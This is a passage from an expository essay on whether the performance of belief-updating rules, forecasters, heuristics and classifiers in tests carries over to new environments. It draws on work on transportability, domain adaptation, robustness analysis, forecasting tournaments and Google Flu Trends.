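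The reasoner can still use the test to set her starting weights. If one of four rules did best in the test, for example, she might start it at 0.7 and the others at 0.1 each. The regret bound then uses ln(1 ÷ starting weight) in place of ln N. If she keeps the same η for 1,000 rounds of real use, the bound falls from 26 to 17 relative to the favoured rule but rises to 35 relative to each of the others.

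A reasoner should not start real use with the weights from the end of the simulation. If a rule did better than a rival by 0.01 a round over 100,000 simulated rounds, it enters real use 1,000 points ahead. A rival that is better by 0.1 a round in the real environment would need 10,000 rounds to catch up. Modest starting weights avoid this delay, as long as outcomes keep arriving. If no outcomes arrive, the weights never change, and she has only the simulation results to rely on.

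## When does a result in one environment carry over to another?

Someone who never finds out how her forecasts turned out can choose a rule only by inference: rule A beat rule B in the test environment, so A will beat B in the deployment environment. The conclusion follows only with several further premises:

- A's lead in the test was not due to luck.
- The deployment environment contains only kinds of case that the test included, in proportions that leave A ahead.
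- Within each kind of case, both rules score as they did in the test.
- The test measured what matters in deployment.
- The choice of rule does not itself change which cases arise.

A test of statistical significance addresses only the role of chance. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that writers on this subject mostly list what may go wrong when a result is applied in a new setting, and rarely state the assumptions that would justify applying it there. They suggest that authors look prudent when they give warnings but invite criticism when they state their assumptions.

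### Reweighting the results

Suppose that both rules give credences about whether a shop's sales will rise next week. Sales are stable at some shops and volatile at others. Rule A is more accurate for the stable shops and rule B for the volatile ones. These are their average Brier scores for each kind of shop and for three mixtures of the two:

| | Stable shops | Volatile shops | 20% volatile | 40% volatile | 60% volatile |
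|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Rule B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

With 20% volatile shops, A averages 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16 and wins. With 60%, A loses, although neither rule's performance at either kind of shop has changed. If v is the share of volatile shops, A averages 0.10 + 0.30v and B averages 0.20 + 0.05v, so the two are equal when v is 0.4.

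If a researcher tests the rules where 20% of shops are volatile and publishes only the averages, 0.16 and 0.21, her readers can't tell that the ranking might reverse. If she publishes the scores for each kind of shop, anyone who knows the share of volatile shops in their own town can work out which rule to use there without another test.

Pearl and Bareinboim analyse the same calculation for medical trials. In their example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment at each age, and someone wants to predict its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, she can take the effects by age from Los Angeles and weight them by the ages of New Yorkers:

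P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age, and the sum runs over all ages. The star marks probabilities in New York, and "do" means that the experimenter assigns the treatment instead of letting people choose it. Pearl and Bareinboim call this equation a transport formula. For updating rules, x is the rule, y is its score and z is the kind of case.

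The formula is correct only if performance within each kind of case is the same in both environments, which is more plausible for some ways of sorting cases than for others. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the trial recorded people's language skills instead of their age. Skills don't affect how anyone responds to the treatment, but they tend to increase with age, which does. If the records show better language skills in New York, New Yorkers may be older, and then the overall result from Los Angeles may not apply to them. But the records could look the same if New Yorkers were the same age and had learned the skills earlier, and then the result would apply unchanged.

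The same problem can arise with the shops. Suppose the researcher can't observe volatility and instead sorts the shops by whether they are in a city. In the test country, half of the shops are in cities. Sales are volatile at 50% of city shops and 10% of the others, or 30% of all shops, so A wins, 0.19 to 0.215. In a second country, 90% of shops are in cities. If the rates of volatility for city shops and other shops are the same as in the test country, 46% of all shops are volatile and B wins, 0.223 to 0.238. But if the second country has more city shops only because it counts smaller towns as cities, 30% of all shops are still volatile and A still wins.

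Pearl and Bareinboim ask researchers to draw a diagram of what causes what, and to mark every variable whose causes may work differently in the new population. Researchers who leave a variable unmarked are claiming that the same mechanism determines it in both populations. Algebraic rules then determine from the diagram whether the result carries over and, if so, by what formula. If every variable is marked, the experiment in the first population doesn't help in the second. Researchers have to use their knowledge of the subject to decide what to mark, because the scores alone don't show why the environments differ.

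### Changes that reweighting misses

The formula also can't deal with a kind of case that was absent from the test. Suppose that a share u of the shops in the deployment environment have only just opened, and that the test included no such shops. Among the rest, 20% are volatile, so A leads by 0.05. If A's average score on new shops is worse than B's by d, A keeps its overall lead only if

(1 − u) × 0.05 > u × d

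If d is 0.5, A loses its lead once new shops make up more than about 9% of the total. In principle d could be as high as 2, the worst possible Brier score, and then 2.5% would be enough. The test results contain no information about d.

Different payoffs are sometimes easier to allow for. Suppose that 20% of shops are volatile, as in the test, but that errors at a volatile shop cost three times as much. If we count those errors three times, A's total is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.40, or 0.32, against 0.31 for B, so B is now the better choice. This works because the test recorded everything that matters. It would not work if the shopkeepers cared about something the test left out, such as how soon a rule becomes confident. For instance, EXPL's slightly worse Brier scores in Douven's coin study did not indicate which rule would keep more of his simulated patients alive.

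People may also react to the rule. If every shop in a town starts using A, they may all order the same goods in the same week, causing shortages and volatile sales. Suppose 20% of shops have volatile sales when everyone uses B, but 60% do when everyone uses A. Then A's score in use is 0.28 and B's is 0.21, although A won a fair test on the original cases.

Pearl and Bareinboim describe a medical version of this, in which researchers find that a drug's effect on cholesterol predicts its effect on heart disease. Manufacturers then rush to sell other products that lower cholesterol, which changes the relation between the drug and cholesterol in the population. The correct average weights each treatment's results by the mix of cases that arises under that treatment. Under some assumptions, researchers can estimate that mix by observing people who already take the drug. For the shops, this would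 mean observing those that already use A. But if only a few do, their results would not be enough to tell what happens when every shop does.

### How large a lead is safe?

Often nobody can list all the kinds of case, but it may be possible to limit how much any score will change. Let a and b be the average Brier scores of A and B in the test, with A ahead, so that a is less than b. Let d be the largest change in either score between the test and deployment. At worst, A's score rises to a + d and B's falls to b − d. A is still ahead if a + d is less than b − d, which is the same as

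b − a > 2d

The ranking therefore stays the same if the gap between the two rules' scores is more than twice the largest change in either score. With 20% volatile shops, A leads by 0.05, so it is certain to stay ahead if both scores change by less than 0.025. If the measured lead has a margin of error, we have to subtract that first. With a margin of 0.02, the lead could be as small as 0.03, so the limit on each change falls to 0.015.

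A ranking can hold even when this condition isn't met. If the share of volatile shops rises from 20% to 30%, A's score worsens by 0.03, which is more than 0.025, but A still wins, 0.19 to 0.215, because B's score worsens too. Only the difference between the two changes affects the ranking, so a change that worsens both scores equally leaves it intact. Rankings are therefore often more stable than scores, as with the slow learner who moved to a town where demand drifted somewhat faster. The condition protects against the worst case, in which one rule's score worsens while the other's improves.

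Small changes in survival rates can reverse a narrow lead. In Douven's simulated hospital, 14 more patients per 10,000 survived under EXPL than under Popper's rule, so the condition guarantees their order only if each rule's survival rate changes by less than 7 per 10,000. Using a different family of death curves reversed their order.

### A bound from machine learning

To use this condition, we need some way to limit the change in a score. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved such a limit for classifiers, which sort items into two classes. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of existing users and then has to work for a new user. Take some set of possible classifiers. For every classifier in the set,

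error in deployment ≤ error in the test + D + λ

Two classifiers in the set may disagree more often in the test than in deployment, or less often. D is the largest difference between those two rates of disagreement for any pair. λ is the lowest sum of test and deployment error rates that any single classifier in the set achieves.

The proof compares the spam filter with the classifier that has the lowest total, called the best classifier here. When the filter misclassifies a message in deployment, either the best classifier does too or the two disagree. The filter's error rate in deployment is therefore at most the best classifier's error rate there plus the rate at which they disagree there. This disagreement rate is at most D higher than in the test. In the test, they disagree only when one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their test error rates.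 Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Suppose the filter is wrong about 5% of test messages, D is 10 percentage points, and the best classifier is wrong about 2% of messages in the test and 3% in deployment, so λ is 5 points. The filter's error rate for the new user is at most 5 + 10 + 5, or 20%. Swapping the two environments in the proof shows that the error rate also can't fall by more than D + λ. By the condition for a stable ranking, one filter is therefore certain to stay ahead of another if its lead in the test is more than 2(D + λ), which is 30 percentage points here, but few filters that anyone would seriously consider differ by that much.

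D and λ are also hard to know before deployment. Estimating D requires messages from the new user, though nobody has to label them as spam or not. Calculating D exactly is intractable for common kinds of classifier, so Ben-David and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two environments apart and estimated D from how well it did. This method underestimates D, but a guarantee needs an overestimate.

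Estimating λ requires knowing which of the new user's messages are spam. One person may want a newsletter that another considers spam, and comparing their unlabelled messages won't reveal that disagreement. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled data from the new environment to estimate λ accurately would not need to transfer a classifier.

They tested the theory on Amazon reviews. Their classifiers had to judge whether reviews of clothing were favourable after learning from reviews of books, DVDs, electronics or kitchenware. They assumed that λ was negligible, because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for any product. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half. Guessing is wrong only half the time, so the bound was worthless as a numerical guarantee. The distance was still useful as a warning, because classifiers that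 had learned from more distant products made more errors.

Their theory also covers how much weight to give the old data once some labelled data from the new environment arrive. In an illustration with figures close to those for the reviews, it is best to ignore the old data completely after about 3,130 new examples, however plentiful the old data are.

All of this concerns error rates, and other measures of loss lead to different bounds. But people who transfer an updating rule to a new environment face a similar unknown. They may be able to check whether the new evidence resembles the old, but not whether it supports the same hypotheses.

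### Models that agree

A researcher who can't measure the deployment environment can build several different test environments and see whether the same rule wins in all of them. Population biologists have long used a similar method, because they rarely have a theory complete enough to give them an accurate model. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If the models lead to similar results, he took what they agree on to be true, even though each model is partly false.

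*Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) explains the method through models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, the average number of predators is r ÷ a and the average number of prey is m ÷ (a × b), where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a measures how readily predators catch prey, and b measures how efficiently they turn prey into offspring. If r is 0.5, m is 0.2, a is 0.01 and b is 0.1, the averages are 50 predators and 200 prey. A pesticide that harms both species might lower r to 0.4 and raise m to 0.3. The averages would then be 40 predators and 300 prey, so the pesticide would increase the number of prey.

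This model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall in regular cycles forever. That prediction no longer holds once the model includes a limit on how many prey the land can support. The pesticide's effect on the balance between the species remains with that limit, and also with a limit on how fast a predator can catch prey.

In Weisberg's account, a scientist first finds a result that a varied set of models share, then finds the common structure that produces it. She interprets this structure as a claim about real populations and investigates which disturbances would stop it from producing the result. She concludes that, other things being equal, if the structure is present, the result will follow.

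Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected to treating agreement among models as evidence. As Weisberg reports their argument, we can be sure a shared result is true only if we know that at least one of the models is true. If all are false, they may agree because they share an error. For example, Douven's Bayesian doctors lost under both families of death curves, which suggests that the exact shape of the curve does not matter. But if both versions used the same threshold for treatment, their agreement is no evidence about what would happen with a better threshold.

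Agreement between the models would be much stronger evidence if their errors were independent. Suppose that each of three simulations has a 20% chance of favouring the wrong rule. The chance that all three do so is 0.8% if their errors are independent, but still 20% if the whole risk comes from one shared assumption. *The epistemic value of independent lies* argues that the independence one prominent defence of the method relies on is unachievable.

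Weisberg agrees that robustness analysis does not itself confirm anything. He thinks the conditional statement is supported because the same kind of mathematics has described populations successfully in the past. To apply it, a scientist must show that the structure exists in the real population and that nothing interferes. He adds that if a sufficiently varied set of models all contain the structure, the real system very likely does too. This seems too optimistic, since modellers may all include a feature because it is convenient. Lehtinen (2026) argues more modestly in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that agreement among models can strengthen the indirect support for a result without making it highly probable.

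### Scientists who share less

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* illustrates how much can depend on the range of models researchers examine. It simulates communities of scientists who all use Bayes' rule and compares ways of sharing results.

Zollman starts with four medical researchers who have credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better than the old one. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better. The old treatment is so well understood that further work on it reveals nothing about which is better. The two who favour the new treatment test it, and both happen to get results that are 1.5 times as likely if it is worse than if it is better. If all four see both results, their credences all end up below one half, the highest at 0.46. They then abandon the new treatment for good, even though it is better. If the most optimistic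 researcher had seen only her own result, her credence would still be 0.56, and she would have continued to test it.

In Zollman's simulations, groups of up to about ten scientists reached the truth more often, but took longer, when they formed a ring in which each saw only her two neighbours' results than when everyone saw everyone's results. Zollman warned readers not to take the exact probabilities of success too seriously, because they depend on how much better the new treatment is. But he said that the networks ranked in the same order for any setting of the parameters, so he expected the ranking to carry over.

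*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations over a much wider range of settings, with at least 10,000 runs of each, and found that sharing less helped only when it was hard to tell which treatment was better. In Zollman's version, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten scientists who each treated 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage was also smaller in larger groups and when each scientist treated more patients per round.

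The fully connected groups never did detectably better than the rings in these simulations, so the results did not contradict Zollman's ranking of the two by accuracy. But over most of the range, the rings' lead was too small to detect, and they still took longer. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected groups reached the truth 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the rings always reached it but took 1,977. Few communities would accept a hundredfold delay to remove an error rate of less than 1%. A ranking by accuracy can therefore hold in a new environment even though the decision based on it should change.

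Some changes to the structure of the model do reverse the ranking of the networks. Rosenstock and colleagues discuss a variant by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which scientists sometimes try the treatment they think is worse. If they do so often enough, the fully connected group does better. Here too, the difference between the networks shrinks as the better treatment becomes easier to identify. The finding that communication structure matters only when inquiry is difficult therefore seems more robust than the ranking.

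Rosenstock and colleagues say that the models are so simplified that nobody has a good sense of which model settings match which real communities. They conclude that their results should somewhat reduce our confidence that limiting communication helps real scientists. In a 2016 preprint of the same article, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner called limiting communication "a robustly poor recommendation." The milder conclusion fits the simulations better, since the ring network did help when the two treatments were nearly equal. Even in such cases, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than hiding data, and that scientists could instead keep testing both theories for longer or require more data before they reject one.

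### Adequate for which purpose?

Zollman's model is too simple to settle how much a real laboratory should share, but it is good enough to show that more communication need not always help. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker defends judging models by whether they are adequate for particular purposes, which she distinguishes from how accurately they represent their targets. Simulations of updating rules can be judged the same way. A simulation that makes every case too easy by the same amount may be adequate for ranking the rules but not for predicting their scores. If a simulation has the wrong share of volatile shops, it may still be adequate for estimating how each rule does at each kind of shop, but it may pick the wrong rule overall.

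Climate scientists have used this approach. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, some recent climate models implied substantially more warming than decades of earlier research had. Scientists gave some of these models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

Assessing a test's adequacy is harder when the people who build it are not the ones who use its results. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses an example from research on microbes to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard for evaluating scientific data when the people who generate the data are separate from those who use them. Someone who publishes a benchmark for updating rules is in a similar position, because she doesn't know in which environments other people will use the winning rule. If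 she publishes the scores for each kind of case, those people can reweight them for their own environments.

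## How well has performance in tests predicted performance elsewhere?

The best evidence on how often benchmark winners go on to win elsewhere comes from researchers who scored the same people, rules or programs on more than one set of problems. Very little of this evidence concerns updating rules themselves, and most of it concerns the habits of human forecasters, simple heuristics, and programs that learned from past data.

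### Small steps in a forecasting tournament

Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in forecasting world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers who gave probabilities for questions such as whether a head of state would lose office by a certain date. They could change their forecasts as often as they liked until the question closed. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed 515 volunteers who worked alone and had changed their forecasts on at least ten questions. There were 481 questions, and half stayed open for 81 days or more.

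Nobody knows what rule, if any, each volunteer was following, so Atanasov and colleagues studied updating habits, measuring how often each person changed a forecast and by how much. To see whether these habits predicted accuracy on other questions, they randomly split each person's questions in half, measured the habits in one half and the Brier scores in the other, and repeated this with 50 different splits.

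The habits were stable. The average size of a person's changes in one half had a correlation of 0.79 with the average size in the other, and for the number of forecasts per question the correlation was 0.98. Accuracy was fairly stable too, at 0.75. People who made small changes in one half tended to have better scores in the other, and so did people who made frequent ones. When Atanasov and colleagues split the volunteers at the median on both habits, these were the average Brier scores on the questions they had set aside:

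| | Infrequent changes | Frequent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Large changes | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Small changes | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters would have scored worse if they had moved in smaller steps. They recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each change had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a president will fall at 25%, then 45%, then 9%. With changes 30% smaller, she would have gone from 25% to 39% to 13.8%. With changes 30% larger, she would have ended at 4.2%. If the president stays, the larger changes give her a better final score. Across all the volunteers, smaller changes made the final Brier scores up to 4% worse, while changes 20% to 30% larger improved them by about 0.3%.

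The people who moved in small steps were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. People who made frequent changes started no better than anyone else but improved over time. A Brier score measures both calibration (whether events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time) and discrimination (how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't). About 85% of the gap in scores between the best and worst groups in the table came from discrimination, which nobody can acquire by copying the size of another person's steps.

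Atanasov and colleagues also checked the forecasts against Augenblick and Rabin's test of volatility. On average, a Bayesian's forecasts should move as much as her uncertainty falls, if we measure movement by the sum of the squared changes and uncertainty by p(1 − p). The forecaster in the example moves by 0.2² + 0.36², or 0.17, while her uncertainty falls by only 0.11. That could be chance for one person on one question, but the volunteers also moved too much on average, except for those who made small changes. This result and the finding that larger changes would have helped slightly could both be true if people react too little to news that matters and also change their forecasts for no good reason.

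About half of the volunteers, chosen at random, received an hour of training, which improved accuracy by 8% to 10%. Their forecast revisions were also 12% smaller on average, and Atanasov and colleagues attribute 29% of the improvement to these smaller revisions. That figure is less certain than the effect of the training, because they randomly assigned who received training but not who made smaller revisions. The training taught people to start from base rates, so their first forecasts may have been better and needed less revision.

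The two halves of the questions came from the same tournament, so the main result shows only that the ranking of habits holds for new questions of the same kind. Atanasov and colleagues repeated the analysis on 175 "superforecasters", the top 2% from each season, who afterwards worked in teams. The superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question, compared with 2.0 in the main analysis, and changed them by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with 20. Small changes still went with better scores, but the link between frequent changes and better scores was much weaker, perhaps because the first revision brings in important news that the sixth does not.

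The relation between step size and accuracy reversed when experts adjusted a statistical model's forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues cite a study by Robert Fildes and others in which small adjustments made such forecasts worse and large ones made them better. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that people judge their own earlier reasoning better than a model's, and that the experts may have made small adjustments to look attentive. They warn that their own results may not hold for sports or drug trials, where a single event can sharply change the odds.

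### Consistency and cancer screening

*Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians* (Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer, 2016) examined whether people whose credences obey Bayes' rule know more about the world. The study involved 133 men, nearly all economists, at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association. It focused on the PSA test for prostate cancer, which many of them had personal reasons to think about.

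The interviewer told each man that, among men in their fifties without symptoms, 5% test positive and 2.5% have the cancer. He then had to estimate two more probabilities: that a man with a positive test has cancer, and that a man with cancer tests positive. Since both describe the same group of men, those who have cancer and also test positive,

P(cancer | positive) × 5% = P(positive | cancer) × 2.5%

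so the first answer must be half the second. The published figures are 34% and 68%. But a man who answers 10% and 20% is equally consistent, which is why Berg and colleagues could measure consistency and accuracy separately. They measured accuracy by the men's estimates of two other numbers, the chance that an American man will receive a diagnosis of prostate cancer in his lifetime (17.7%) and the chance that he will die of it (2.8%).

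Inconsistency had almost no correlation with inaccuracy (−0.042). The 24 perfectly consistent men's estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 2.5 for the others, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Berg and colleagues calculate that they would very probably have detected a true correlation of one third. They could have missed a weaker one, since with 125 usable answers the margin of error runs from about −0.22 to 0.13.

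This is good evidence that we can't identify well-informed people by checking whether their credences fit together, but much weaker evidence about the value of Bayes' rule. The men did not revise their credences as evidence arrived, and no theorem implies that someone who can work out a ratio will know how many men die of prostate cancer.

Bayes' rule would have helped the men on the question where it was relevant. On average, they estimated that 72% of those with cancer test positive, close to the published 68%. If they had halved that number, they would have put the chance of cancer after a positive test at 36%, close to the published 34%, but their average answer was 47%. The perfectly consistent men's answers centred on the published 34%, while the other men's centred on about 42%.

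Neither kind of quality seems to have affected what the men did. Berg and colleagues found that advice from doctors and relatives explained who had taken the test, but found no evidence that beliefs about the risks did. Researchers will not find much harm from inconsistency in such decisions, because people were not acting on their credences.

### Explanation in the urn task

Douven reported in 2016 that people in an urn task who gave more weight to explanation were also more accurate. This is the most direct human evidence for explanatory updating, but the proof about the Brier score seems to rule out such a result. In the version Douven describes, one urn holds 30 black balls and 10 white ones, the other holds 15 black and 25 white, and a fair coin toss decides which urn is used. The participants know all this, so the task meets the conditions of the proof.

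However, the comparison was between people, and few people use Bayes' rule exactly. After one black ball, the correct credence in the first urn is about 67%. Someone who gives the likelihoods about half their proper weight, as Zhu and colleagues' pooled figures suggest people do, would say 59%. If she also raises her credence because the first urn explains a black ball well, she may end up closer to 67%. The same increase would take a perfect Bayesian above the correct figure. So the finding may well be correct, but it doesn't show that an explanatory rule would improve on Bayes' rule for someone able to follow it. It also comes from a single laboratory task, and we would need to test whether the same people remain more accurate in tasks where they don't underreact to evidence.

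### Fitting and predicting

Research on decision heuristics has a longer record of testing methods on new data. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein used 20 real data sets to compare methods of judging which of two objects had the higher value. Multiple regression fitted the data best, but take-the-best, the heuristic that relies on a single cue, did best on the objects they had held back. The ranking by fit therefore did not carry over to prediction even within the same population, because of the bias and variance effects explained earlier. Parpart and colleagues later had success with moderately strong priors, so the result counts against unrestrained regression more than against using all the cues.

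Such tests divide one set of objects at random. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, call this out-of-sample testing. They distinguish it from out-of-population testing, in which the new cases come from a different population, such as another region or a future period. Only out-of-population testing allows for events unlike anything in the first set.

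One heuristic that researchers have tested on later data helps companies identify which past customers will buy again. It predicts that a customer will return if she has bought something in the last few months. Managers at an airline and a clothing firm set the limit at nine months. With this limit, the heuristic misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing firm's, compared with 27% and 25% for a statistical model fitted to the first half of the data. At an online CD shop, the two did equally well. The heuristic therefore did at least as well as the model at all three businesses, but its lead ranged from zero to eight percentage points.

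Results vary more in broader comparisons. In a 1998 book on forecasting, William Sherden concluded that economists' forecasts were more accurate than simple rules for stable quantities such as government spending, less accurate for volatile ones such as interest rates, and about as accurate for economic growth. In the statistician Spyros Makridakis's forecasting competitions, simple methods often did as well as complex ones, but a complex method won the fourth competition. A method's ranking in one of these competitions is a poor guide to its ranking in the next unless we know what kind of quantity is being forecast.

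### Forecasting the flu

Google Flu Trends is the best-documented case of a test score failing to predict later performance. It used Google searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu. Its makers chose 45 of 50 million search queries, fitted a model to data from 2003 to 2007, and tested it on data from 2007 and 2008. In that test, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

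In 2009 the program missed the outbreak of swine flu, which came in summer. Google raised the number of variables to about 160. From August 2011 to September 2013, the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than half. Google revised it twice more and shut it down in 2015.

The test score was misleading because it came from a period without an unusual outbreak and because it was a correlation. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* that forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15. The estimates could therefore have been inaccurate even if the correlation had carried over exactly.

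The recency heuristic predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal last week's. It is the delta rule with a learning rate of 1, so this was a real-world test of a rule for updating estimates, though not credences. From March 2007 to August 2015, its average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. The heuristic was closer in most weeks in all ten regions of the United States. A regression on last week's figure did about as well as the heuristic.

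There is a catch in the way they measured this. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which publishes the official figures, revises them later, and the main analysis used the revised ones. A forecaster at the time would have had only the first reports. Katsikopoulos and colleagues reran the comparison with these, for the weeks in which they were available:

| | Revised figures | First reports |
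|---|---|---|
| Recency heuristic | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |

With the first reports, the regression had an error of 0.24 and did better than the heuristic, which it had previously tied. The heuristic still did better than Google Flu Trends.

The heuristic's forecast arrives late in the week it concerns, because the official figure for the previous week is not published until Friday. Google updated its estimate daily. A hospital that wanted a forecast on Monday would have had to apply the heuristic to a figure a week older, and the published errors do not measure how accurate that forecast would have been.

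Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, thinks Katsikopoulos and colleagues confuse simplicity with adaptability when they present the result as a success for simplicity. Suppose that flu normally accounts for 2% of visits and suddenly rises to 5%. A model that still assumes an average of 2% will be about three points too low every week until somebody corrects it. The recency heuristic is three points too low once, and the next week it starts from the new level. In a stable period, the heuristic is less accurate than a forecaster who knows the average, because it carries last week's random noise into this week's forecast. If the noise is independent from week to week, the variance of its error is twice as large. A complex model could also adapt to such shifts if its makers designed it to.

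Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tested a rule that predicts this week will be like the same week a year ago, and the result supports her. The rule's average error was 0.73 percentage points, nearly twice that of Google Flu Trends. Both rules use one past observation and have no parameters to fit, so simplicity can't explain why one did well and the other badly. Flu changes little from one week to the next but differs from season to season, so last week's figure was a much better guide than last year's.

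Castle also argues that strict enough statistical tests can stop a large model from fitting noise. A test with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would keep only about one of 10,000 irrelevant variables. Katsikopoulos and colleagues reply that Google had already cut 50 million queries to 45. A strict test guards against coincidences in the old data, but it doesn't show which real relationships will last. For example, when newspapers write about flu, healthy people search for it too. Ben Taieb and Taylor mention a related difficulty in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, the "prophet dilemma", in which a forecast changes the behaviour it was meant to predict.

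The recency heuristic has its own bad environments. Castle notes that it can't keep up with an epidemic that is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, it forecasts half the true number each time. In their reply, Katsikopoulos and colleagues consider rules that also use the latest change:

forecast = last figure + a × (last figure − the figure before it)

With a = 0 this is the recency heuristic, and with a = 1 it forecasts that the latest change will repeat. If weekly cases go from 100 to 200 to 400, the recency heuristic forecasts 200 for the third week and the a = 1 rule forecasts 300. For flu from 2004 to 2007, the best value of a was 0.44. The same value gave slightly smaller average errors than the recency heuristic over the next eight years. The fitted rule was thus modestly successful on new data, even though those years included a pandemic and the years used to fit it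 did not.

We should still be careful about calling the recency heuristic's victory a successful prediction, because Katsikopoulos and colleagues chose the rule after Google Flu Trends had failed. Other researchers had also already shown in 2014 that regressions on earlier official reports were more accurate. The recency heuristic had no settings to tune, which limits how far hindsight could help. But they still knew the outcome when they chose it, and the choice mattered, since using last year's figure instead gave poor predictions.

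### Trained classifiers and language models

Machine-learning researchers routinely test programs on data that differ from the training data. Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that, across many image classifiers, accuracy on images like those used in training strongly predicted accuracy on images that differed from them. Plotted against each other on a suitable scale, the two accuracies fell close to a straight line. Accuracy was often much lower on the different images, but the ranking of the classifiers stayed much the same.

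The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relation for some kinds of artificial distortion and for images of tissue from different hospitals. Later researchers found data sets on which the classifiers that did better on familiar images did worse on shifted ones. So the line needs to be checked in each new environment, which, as with the bound for spam filters, requires correct answers from that environment.

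In 2025, Qiu and colleagues trained language models to recommend flights to simulated customers. The models had to work out from each choice what the customer cared about, such as price or the number of stops, and they learned to do this by reproducing the guesses of a program that updated by Bayes' rule. The training improved their flight recommendations, and the trained models also did better than untrained ones when Qiu and colleagues then tested them on hotels and web shopping.

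This study comes closer than any of the human studies to testing whether one way of updating carries over from a simulation to other environments. The advantage of training did carry over, but we can't infer that the models were applying Bayes' rule in the new tasks. They may have learned something less specific, such as to pay attention to a customer's earlier choices. In the new tasks, as in the old one, the model had to infer a customer's preferences from a series of choices, and all of them were still tests rather than real use.

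### What carried over

A score and a ranking can fare differently, and some of these studies could reveal only one of them:

| Comparison | New setting | Score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and large changes of forecast | Other questions in the same tournament | Not the aim of the study | Held |
| Small and large changes of forecast | Adjusting a statistical model's forecasts | Not comparable | Reversed |
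| Consistent and inconsistent economists | Knowledge of cancer rates | Not comparable | No advantage for consistency |
| Regression and take-the-best | From fitted data to data held back | Fell | Reversed |
| Heuristic and statistical model for customers | Three businesses | Varied | Held in two, tied in the third |
| Google Flu Trends | Later years | Failed | No simple rival in the original test |
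| Recency heuristic and Google Flu Trends | From revised figures to first reports | Worsened | Held |
| Image classifiers | Shifted images | Usually fell | Often held, with exceptions |
| Trained and untrained language models | Hotels and web shopping | Not comparable | Held |

Rankings carried over to new settings more often than scores did, as we would expect from the argument about changes that affect every rule. The table has too few cases, and they are too varied, to estimate how often either carries over. Researchers may also be more likely to publish striking failures or clear successes than mixed results. The table also doesn't show how similar the new settings were to the old ones. Most of the rankings that held were between tasks of the same kind. The two reversals occurred when forecasters began correcting someone else's work and when researchers applied methods to data that hadn't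 been used to fit them.

None of these studies took an updating rule that had won in a simulation and tested it in practice. Part of the reason is that a simulation's designer supplies the likelihoods, while the record of a forecasting tournament contains only people's forecasts and the outcomes. To compare EXPL with Bayes' rule on whether a president will lose power, somebody would have to estimate how probable each item of news was if he was going to lose power and if he was not. Two people would give different estimates, and the difference between their estimates could easily be larger than the difference between the rules.
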